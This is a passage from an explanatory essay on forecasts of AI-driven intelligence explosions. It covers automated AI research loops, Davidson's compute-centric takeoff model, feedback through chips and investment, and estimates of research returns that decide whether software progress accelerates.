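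In interviews with Patel in 2023, Shulman brought many of these ideas together. He treated AI research as a process with inputs and outputs, and asked whether doubling the work that goes into AI more than doubles what comes out. He also argued that an explosion would be well under way before any AI matched people at everything, because weaker systems could already do much of the research if there were enough of them.

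### One round of the loop

Suppose a laboratory has a model, A, that can do most of its researchers' work. Many copies of A read the results of past experiments and propose changes, such as a new learning rate schedule. Other copies write the code and train small models with and without each change. Most changes fail. The laboratory tests the promising ones on several larger models and uses scaling laws to estimate whether the gains will hold in a full training run.

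Meanwhile, other copies of A prepare what the next model will learn from. They write and filter text, and they build training environments, which are practice tasks that can be scored automatically. For example, a task might be to repair a broken program so that it passes a set of tests. Still others improve the software that spreads a training run across thousands of chips, or help design the chips.

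The laboratory then combines the changes that worked and uses a large share of its chips to train B, a new model with its own parameters. The training run may last months. After testing B, the laboratory copies it onto the chips that were running A, and B starts the next round as a better researcher than A.

Some gains arrive much sooner than others. Better tools or a more efficient way of running models can help every copy of A within days. A better training method takes effect only with B. A new chip design takes effect only after a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them, and by then the laboratory may have trained several more models.

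Yudkowsky's seed AI rewrote itself, so it didn't face the delays of developing a successor. In the newer loop, an AI's work goes into a successor instead of changing the AI itself, and each successor requires a training run as well as all the failed experiments before it.

A seed AI was one program working alone, while the copies of A belong to an organisation with a budget, managers and human colleagues. The laboratory can use many copies to test ideas in parallel, but somebody has to divide up the work, check it and decide who gets the chips. The human staff give up their tasks gradually, so the loop has no obvious starting date. A process that needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware is also harder to start in secret than a program on rented computers.

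### Counting the workers

The chips that trained a model give a rough idea of how many copies its developer could run. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to generate one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes three times as much, since working out how each parameter should change adds another 4N per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes 6ND FLOP, and the same amount of calculation could generate

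6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The model's size cancels out. If the training run processed D tokens in T seconds and each worker produces s tokens a second, the cluster can run 3D/(T·s) workers at once.

The Chinchilla rule recommends a D of about 20 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters. If training on that many tokens took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the same cluster could generate 60 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or 6.9 million a second. At 10 tokens a second per worker, which is faster than most people read, that is about 690,000 workers in parallel. Because they would work around the clock, their time would equal that of 2.9 million full-time employees working 40-hour weeks.

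This figure is probably too high. During training, a chip stays busy by processing many tokens together. A model that is writing has to finish one token before starting the next, and for each token the chip must fetch the parameters and the model's record of the text so far from memory. Developers run many copies together so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them, but the chips still do less useful arithmetic per second than in training. If they do only a quarter as much, the estimate falls from 690,000 workers to about 170,000.

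Long reasoning reduces the number further. Reasoning models write pages of working before they answer, and a token of working takes as much compute as a token of the answer. If each token of finished work requires ten tokens in total, 170,000 workers become 17,000. The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to read code and documents, and the chips the workers need for their experiments.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. A leading developer owns more chips than a single training run uses, and smaller, cheaper models can do the easier tasks.

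Even 17,000 would be a large addition to the field. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that thousands of people work on frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, which is close to the uncorrected figure of 2.9 million.

The number of workers that the training cluster could run would also grow quickly. At the current growth in compute, the Chinchilla rule requires about 2.2 times as much training text each year, so the number of workers would grow at the same rate if training runs stayed the same length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a broader estimate that includes smarter and more efficient models as well as more chips to run them. It finds that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster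 than that of humans, while the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work, but once AI labour rivals human labour, the total would start to grow at something like the AI rate.

Counting workers is still a poor way to measure research. It means treating each copy as equal to a human researcher, and it leaves out how well hundreds of thousands of them would work in parallel. If Sandberg was right that a thousand people working for ten years get more done than ten thousand working for one, the copies will speed up research by much less than a proportional amount.

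### What is the "self"?

Nothing in this loop clearly improves itself. Yampolskiy noticed the same problem with a program that rewrites itself. After a few generations, new code would have replaced most of the original program, so "self" could not refer to the code. He suggested reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This describes A and B quite well, except for the words "source-code", because a laboratory could train B with much the same code as A. Most of the difference would then lie in parameters set by training, which nobody wrote.

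Almost any system performs better with more memory or faster processors, but Yampolskiy didn't count this as recursive improvement, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, not merely buy more of the kind it has. This standard excludes part of the newer picture, because running 690,000 copies of A only adds hardware, however much work they do. The process becomes recursive when their work makes B a better researcher than A.

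He treated human scientists working with ever better software as an "indirect" form of recursive improvement. In the direct form, the system makes all the changes itself. Today's laboratories still improve AI indirectly, though AI now does much more of the work than it did in 2015.

Writing about language models in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that an improvement loop depends on an automatic signal that can stand in for human judgment. Code and mathematics have such signals because a computer can check the answers, but no comparable check can tell whether a research question is worth asking. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled the questions behind papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, and the researchers graded the results. The agents could build the setup for an experiment,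 but they failed to change course when an approach was plainly not working.

He also points out that the many agents in a swarm share the same training, and says that this kind of loop needs variety. Without it, he expects feedback like the howl of a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

The microphone is a good comparison for a model that learns only from its own unchecked output. It fits AI research less well, because experiments bring in information from outside the loop. They show whether a new training method lowers the loss, regardless of what the model predicted. Salvaggio's point about judgment is harder to answer. Someone has to decide which experiments get scarce chips and when to give up on an idea, and copies of one model may well all make the same mistake.

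Whether there is self-improvement depends on what counts as the "self". A single model that trains a better one doesn't improve itself, because it is unchanged afterward. A company, including its staff and computers, has been improving itself for as long as it has used its own products to make better ones. If the "self" is the AI systems and their chips without the people, self-improvement begins only when they can continue the work without human help.

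### Two definitions from 2026

The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute, published on 30 November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, which needs no human intervention. That definition is narrower than the usual one, in which each gain in ability only has to help produce the next.

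By this definition, recursive self-improvement has not yet begun. According to AISI, agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, a kind of judgment that Salvaggio doubts a machine can supply. AISI adds that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI has more influence on the next.

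GovAI defines an intelligence explosion by its speed, as a period in which years of AI progress take months or less. The definition does not require a program that reads its own code, and human researchers can still be involved. The authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Either could happen without the other. A laboratory might automate all of its research and still progress little faster, because its AI researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Or AI might do enough of the work to compress years of progress into months while people still choose the goals. GovAI reads the preliminary evidence as showing that the feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns to research and tasks that are hard to automate. AISI is more cautious and says there are reasons why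 progress could slow down as well as speed up. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, records both agreement and disagreement among specialists at a July 2025 workshop on how far the automation of AI research could go.

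## How do compute-centric models forecast a takeoff?

Whether automated research would compress years of progress into months depends on how much better AI still has to get, and on how fast it improves as it does more of the research. Compute-centric models express both in terms of training compute. They assume that developers could use roughly today's methods to build AI that can do all human cognitive work, given a large enough training run. A new kind of AI might invalidate that assumption, but making it lets forecasters replace a vague question with one about costs and growth rates.

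### Bio Anchors

The method comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, then projected when a developer could afford that much. People call the report Bio Anchors because several of its estimates start from biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a human brain does while growing up, or the amount it took for evolution to produce one.

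Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson breaks her model into three factors in a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The most subjective is the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra spread her probabilities over many factors of ten and allowed that no amount might be enough. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets make the largest training run bigger. In the model, transformative AI arrives when the largest training run meets the requirement.

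Suppose training a transformative model needs 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that the largest run so far used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $10 million. The model needs about 300 billion times more compute than that run used. If developers eventually spend $200 billion on a single run, the extra money covers a factor of 20,000. Better algorithms and chips must supply the remaining factor of 17 million, which is 24 doublings. Bio Anchors assumes that each doubles in efficiency every two and a half years, so together they supply a doubling every 15 months, and 24 doublings take 30 years.

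In this calculation, AI contributes nothing to its own development. Algorithms and chips improve at a steady rate until transformative AI arrives, so the model gives a date for its arrival but little information about how sudden the change would be. Davidson's two main changes were to make progress depend on research spending and to let AI do part of the research before it could do all of it.

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

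Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020 and included the mental part of physical jobs, such as interpreting what a plumber sees under a sink. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to reorganise their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run an AI in place of every person doing those tasks.

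The measure covers what AI could do, and actual use might lag far behind. Davidson chose 20% as the starting point because AI could reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, while at 50% it might already have transformed the economy. Workers earn about half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, so automating 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

He measured the distance between the two points in effective compute:

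effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Better training methods and more chips both increase effective compute. If today's algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

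He had only indirect evidence for this. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of 90,000. A comparison with human brains would give a much smaller factor. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so if the pattern held, a brain ten times larger would add 120. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much compute, which would make the gap a factor of 100.

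The comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single quantity, but AI has advantages over people, such as a huge memory and an inability to get bored. These may let it automate many tasks long before it can do the rest. Machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating everything. Training might also take far more compute for tasks that last a month than for tasks that last ten seconds, and that alone would make the gap larger than 100,000.

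But the tasks in a job depend on one another, and it usually takes decades to reorganise a business so that a machine can do a fifth of them. If firms have only a few years, an AI that is useful for 20% of the work may have to be nearly as capable as one that can do all of it, which would narrow the gap. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000, so Davidson's 10,000 is a compromise between them.

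### Progress without AI's help

To find out how quickly developers could cross the gap, Davidson split the effective compute of the largest training run into three parts:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

He modeled research on algorithms and chips using semi-endogenous growth models, a standard tool in economics. In these models, progress comes from accumulated research effort, and each improvement usually takes more effort than the last. He estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on AI software research had doubled algorithmic efficiency about 1.25 times. If cumulative spending grew by 25% a year, algorithmic efficiency would grow by 31% a year and double every 2.2 years.

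Chip research had produced much larger gains, with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending. But chip companies have been spending for decades, so even a large increase in this year's budget adds little to the total. If growth in annual spending jumped from 5% to 17% a year, the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing by 10% a year. Davidson therefore expected FLOP per dollar to double only every three years at first.

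He expected spending to grow slowly until "wake up", the point at which investors and governments recognise what AI could be worth. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, global spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit.

Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once the share stops rising. The rising share contributes a factor of ten, and the other sources of growth contribute the remaining factor of a thousand in about eight years. In a more detailed simulation, with extra bottlenecks but still no help from AI, the same growth took about 12 years.

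### What automation adds

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI programmed, repeats the same few steps. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, then the share of tasks an AI trained with that much compute could do. In the central scenario, 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. AI then takes over its share of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Algorithms and chips improve faster, and higher economic output pays for more chips, so the next training run is larger than it would otherwise be.

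Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research field. The human researchers can concentrate on the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much work. If AI keeps up on its own half, total output doubles. AI may do far more than keep up, because there can be many more copies of it than there are researchers, but the tasks left to people then hold back the total. Davidson used a standard formula from economics for this:

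Y = [x·a^ρ + (1 − x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output compared with its level before automation, x is the share of tasks AI does, and a and h are the amounts of work that go into each AI task and each human task. ρ determines how much a shortage of one kind of work limits output. Davidson's best guess was −0.5, which implies a fairly strong limit.

Once people concentrate on the remaining tasks, h equals 1/(1 − x). If AI does only as much work per task as people do, Y is also 1/(1 − x). If AI does unlimited work on its own tasks, the first term goes to zero because ρ is negative, and Y becomes 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64, so most of the speed-up comes late. The gain is also short-term, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

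The full model also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do by thinking, since chip research needs laboratory equipment and software research needs compute for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no new equipment would speed up chip research about a hundredfold, but raise total economic output only about sixfold.

In the central scenario, help from AI shortened the crossing from about 12 years to about five.

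### A median of three years

Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value. He threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. The median crossing took 2.9 years, with 10% of runs taking less than 0.8 years and 10% taking more than 12.5. The median is shorter than the central scenario's five years, partly because these exclusions reduced the typical gap and partly because in many runs AI research was easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Measured from the point when AI can do 20% of the tasks in AI and chip research, the median rises to 4.3 years.

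The simulations show how late the acceleration comes. These are the median times for each quantity to double:

| Years before full automation | Algorithmic efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

In the model, algorithms are improving only slightly faster five years before the end than ten years before it. As Davidson pointed out, the model's doubling times for world output are almost certainly too short, because it has firms start using new AI immediately.

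Davidson also varied the inputs one at a time. The compute needed for full automation mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. A low compute requirement shortens the crossing in two ways. It limits how large the gap can be, and it means the largest training run is still using a small share of the world's chips when the crossing begins, so the developer can scale up quickly just by buying more of them. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median crossing fell to 1.7 years, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

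If the compute required for full automation stays the same, a larger gap slows takeoff in Davidson's sense but brings full automation earlier. AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute, and so sooner, which gives it more time to speed up research. This is much of the reason his median date is ten years earlier than the 2053 he got from Bio Anchors, even though he used the same estimates of the compute required.

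### A simple case

A calculation with fixed growth rates shows how much each input matters. Suppose spending on the largest run triples every year, chips give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. The first two figures are slightly below Epoch AI's current estimates. Effective compute then grows 3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5 times a year, and a gap of 10,000 takes

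ln 10,000 / ln 10.5 ≈ 3.9 years.

Now suppose AI doubles the speed of algorithmic research. Two years of progress fit into one, so the yearly factor is squared, from 2.5 to 6.25. Effective compute then grows 26-fold a year, and the crossing takes 2.8 years. This shortens the takeoff by little more than a quarter, because spending and chips contribute the same growth as before.

If budgets stop growing, AI's help matters more. Improvements in chips and algorithms alone would take 7.4 years to cross the gap, and doubling the speed of algorithmic research would cut this to 4.2 years.

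In practice, AI's help would increase along the way. Suppose budgets are growing again and AI speeds up algorithmic research 1.3 times during the first tenfold step, roughly the effect Davidson expected from automating 20% of research tasks. If the speed-up then rises to 2, 4 and 10 times in the next three steps, the four steps take about 10.5, 8.5, 5.4 and 2.6 months, or 27 months in total.

### Doubts about the inputs

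The Full Takeoff Model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty lesser ones, and many of them are guesses. A forecaster can unintentionally adjust so many inputs until the answer looks sensible. The median date of 2043 was close to what many people who followed AI already believed. The three-year takeoff is less suspect, since few people had a figure in mind beforehand. Davidson's best defence is that he reported which inputs matter and published an interactive version where anyone can change them. This makes the guesses easy to examine, though they may still be wrong.

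Another doubt is whether ability would rise as steadily with effective compute as the model assumes. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected a sudden jump, like the one they saw between apes and people. Davidson found the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing, and put the chance of one worth more than ten years of ordinary progress at 6%. He also pointed out that takeoff could be fast without a jump. Even if progress was continuous, he put the chance of takeoff taking less than a year at about 15%.

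The model also leaves out the time developers need to collect data and build training environments, the time laboratories need to adopt new AI, and the time researchers need to move to new work when a machine takes over the old. Davidson allowed for these delays by generally lengthening his personal forecast by about 30%, but he also gave more weight to very short takeoffs because of possible jumps. His median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

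Davidson should have given data more attention. He admitted that the supply of high-quality data, unlike chips or algorithms, was not already doubling every one to three years. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 10,000 times as much compute needs 100 times as much text. His model doesn't track the resulting shortage, which algorithms that learn more from each piece of data would reduce.

### What events have overtaken

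Several of the 2023 inputs now look much too low. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithms doubled in efficiency every two and a half years, a factor of about 1.3 a year. He called this conservative, since most measurements in particular fields already showed doublings every one to two years. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for language models, all of them higher. For the main stage of training, they range from a factor of 1.5 a year for small models to about 3, and for the whole process they go up to 10. One estimate for the largest models is 2.5 a year, which means a doubling about every nine months.

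Davidson's forecasts for spending and chip prices imply that the world's annual purchases of AI compute would double about every 18 months after the wake-up. The total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. The central scenario put the wake-up in about 2034, but actual spending took off roughly a decade earlier. In the model, human effort in AI software research grows by 20% to 25% a year, while total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Some of these people came from elsewhere in the field, so total effort has grown more slowly.

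Davidson argued that developers could make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer, for example by having it write many answers and choose the best. In his central scenario, this brought full automation forward by about five years. The idea is one of his less noticed ones, but it has held up well, since reasoning models, which arrived the year after his report, work on much the same principle.

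Newer growth rates bring Davidson's dates much closer. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had improved 2.5 times a year since 2020, that would be worth about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, 2,000 times less than the 10³² Davidson associated with automating 20% of tasks. If the effective compute of the largest run then grew 10.5 times a year without help from AI, it would pass 10³² in late 2028. It would pass 10³⁶, his level for full automation, in 2032, compared with 2044 for full automation in his central scenario.

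However, the cost of the largest training run would have to rise more than 2,000-fold in those seven years, which is hardly possible without the kind of economic growth the model predicts. The two thresholds are also guesses. Davidson acknowledged that nobody has a good measure of what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate, so it is hard to tell how far away the 20% mark is.

### The loops through chips

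Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, examined what happens once AI does all of the work of AI research. They distinguished three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves AI software, though the strength of this loop is uncertain. The other two are slower. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them.

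Growth in each loop speeds up or slows down depending on r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is added back to the input, which grows by 1%. At 400 units of input, growing by 1% takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to keep the same pace. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, because output has then more than doubled, and slows down if r is below 1. Human population had an r above 1 for most of history, because more people had more ideas about farming. It took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

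For chip design, they began with Davidson's earlier estimate that each doubling of research had doubled FLOP per dollar five times. They attributed about 60% of that to thinking rather than equipment, which gives an r of 3. Better chips would also make AI researchers more capable, by allowing larger training runs, as well as more numerous, which might raise r to 6. They then lowered it to about 4 because good ideas are running out, and somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is near its physical limits. These adjustments are rough, but r would still be above 1 if the final estimate were halved. They gave this loop about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

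The chance was about 80% for chip production. If robots can do all the work of building factories, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement the robots make to robot technology raises r, although scarce raw materials could lower it.

The values of r add up when the loops run together, so Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design combined, and about 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation and other limits people might impose.

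The value of r determines whether a loop speeds up, but not how long each cycle takes. New chip designs can't be used until factories produce them, and automating chip production requires large numbers of capable robots. So the loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to start. If the software loop turns out to be too weak alone, an explosion could still happen, but only as fast as factories allow.

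### The loop through money

Revenue from AI can also speed up its development. A company with a better model earns more money, spends it on more chips and trains an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is already happening within AI companies, even though AI's effect on the whole economy is still modest.

Compute-centric models measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities around it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose 1% more training compute makes a model 0.3% more capable, and 1% more capability brings in 2% more revenue. Then 1% more compute leads to 0.6% more revenue to spend on chips, and the loop by itself can't keep growth accelerating. If 1% more capability brought in 4% more revenue, the product would be 1.2, and growth would accelerate even if algorithms didn't improve.

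In his 2023 model, Davidson assumed one rate of spending before the wake-up and another after it, with no real theory of investment behind them. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a later model from Epoch AI, supplies one by combining a compute-based account of AI development with a model of the economy in which people decide how much to invest based on what they expect to gain.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) present the GATE model as a way to connect two groups with very different views of AI's effect on growth. Some economists, including Daron Acemoglu, expect AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. GATE produces very fast growth more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected, and the returns justify much larger investments in AI than companies were making in 2025.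 Heavy spending therefore looks reasonable if automation proceeds as the model assumes, but this result is not independent evidence that it will.

### When the loops combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for acceleration when progress in one field of research feeds into others. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

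A made-up example with two fields shows how weak loops can add up. Suppose that 1% better software makes new software improvements come 0.5% faster, and that 1% better chips add another 0.6%. Suppose the same holds for improvements to chips. With the other field held fixed, growth in either one slows, because a 1% gain speeds up new improvements by less than 1%. But when both are 1% better, new improvements come 1.1% faster in both, so growth accelerates. For larger networks, all these effects go in a table, and growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

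The condition for explosive growth depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use past data for the first two and calculate that AI would have to automate only 13% of tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive. Automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have fallen much more slowly than returns elsewhere.

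The 13% is so low partly because the model's formula always lets more of one kind of work make up for a shortage of another, although with diminishing effect. In Davidson's 2023 model, a ρ of −0.5 meant that the remaining human tasks could limit total output. The 2026 paper treats such bottlenecks as important and shows that growth can still become explosive despite them, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

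Timing can also vary widely once the threshold is crossed. In a simple simulation without bottlenecks, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means only that growth would, before then, reach some limit that the model leaves out. If the loops are barely strong enough to cross the threshold, the same process could take many decades.

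## Could better software alone sustain an explosion?

The loop in which AI improves AI software is the only one of the three that can run without new chips. If it can keep accelerating by itself, the result is a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms and data on a fixed stock of chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this could well happen.

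The argument assumes that AI can already do all the work of AI research. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If the algorithm makes training more efficient instead, the laboratory can train a more capable researcher with the same compute. In both cases, better software increases the effort going into the next improvement. But since the easiest improvements come first, progress accelerates only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

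Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

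If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, each three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many such doublings would fit into 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so progress would have to reach some limit before then. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a doubling that takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, since twice as many AIs then need the same time.

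### The condition for acceleration

Economists express the same idea with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If A is the efficiency of software and R is research effort, then A grows at the rate

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β), where c is a constant.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, while at λ = 0.6 it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c · R^λ · A^(−β). If R stays the same, each doubling of A divides this rate by 2^β.

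Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in step with A. Replacing R with a multiple of A gives

growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This is the same r as before, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the factor is 0.93. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 and the third 5.2, and the infinite series adds up to about 7.5 years. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

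An r above 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a sudden jump. When r is 1.2 in this example, software is improving only about 15% faster after a year than at the start. The first ten doublings take 3.7 years, the next ten take 1.9, and the ten after that take less than one, so most of the acceleration comes at the end, when the formula is least reliable.

For a given r, how quickly progress accelerates also depends on how much work is duplicated. If r is still 1.2 but no work is duplicated (λ = 1), the end point comes after 4.6 years instead of 7.5. If λ is only 0.3, it comes after nearly 15.

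Software could improve quickly for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

A growing supply of chips would also keep a weak loop going. Research effort would grow through both more chips and better software, and the growth rate of software would settle at r/(1 − r) times that of chips. At r = 0.8, each doubling of the chip supply would eventually bring four doublings of software. This would be very fast, but still steady exponential growth rather than an explosion, unless the growth rate of the chip supply was rising.

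### Measuring r

Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research, but past human research gives some idea of it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared improvements in several kinds of software with the effort that went into them. For four fields, it used the average rate of efficiency improvement and the number of people who had published on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
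|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All the medians are above 1, but the data behind them are thin. Each field contributes a single rate of improvement, and the number of authors is a crude measure of effort because it treats everyone who published as equally productive and leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. The figure for reinforcement learning measures savings in training data rather than compute. SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, are the only field whose whole interval lies above 1. But Erdil and colleagues inferred the doubling time for SAT solvers from another paper's statement that algorithms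 had contributed at least as much as hardware, which they assumed had doubled every two years.

They had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, with 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which suggests an r of 0.55/0.23, or 2.4. But this ratio is right only if both have grown steadily for long enough that diminishing returns show up in full. A statistical model that didn't assume this gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The best-measured case therefore falls below the threshold, though not by a clear margin. The estimate is also an awkward guide to the value of extra researchers, because it measures effort in computer tests.

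Separating λ from β is harder still. When effort and output both grow smoothly, the data show the ratio of λ to β but little about either value alone. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in data for the whole American economy, where 67 years of data held only about as much information as three independent observations. For computer vision, their 90% interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6.

Language models matter most here, and Eth and Davidson reported that a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI put r at least as high for these models as for computer vision. Later, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates of r for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill concluded that the data were weak and the models probably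 misspecified, and called for experiments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which relied on the earlier estimates, also called the evidence inconclusive but found accelerating software progress plausible enough to prepare for.

### What the estimates imply

GovAI's *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Averaging the three subfields gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Training efficiency now doubles every four and a half months. From that starting pace, progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months, when a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

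This calculation depends heavily on a λ above 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Duplicated work would push λ below 1. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about three years. Software would also have to improve about a millionfold by then, compared with less than four hundredfold in the original calculation, so it would be much more likely to reach a limit before the speed-up arrived.

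Chan and colleagues acknowledge several other reasons why r might be wrong. The estimates come from a period when compute was growing fast, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on that growth. They also measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently models run. Economists have tested formulas like this one mainly on fields that improve by a few percent a year. On the other hand, most estimates leave out what developers gain after the main stage of training, such as through better tools, and a few brilliant researchers may contribute more than any number of mediocre ones.

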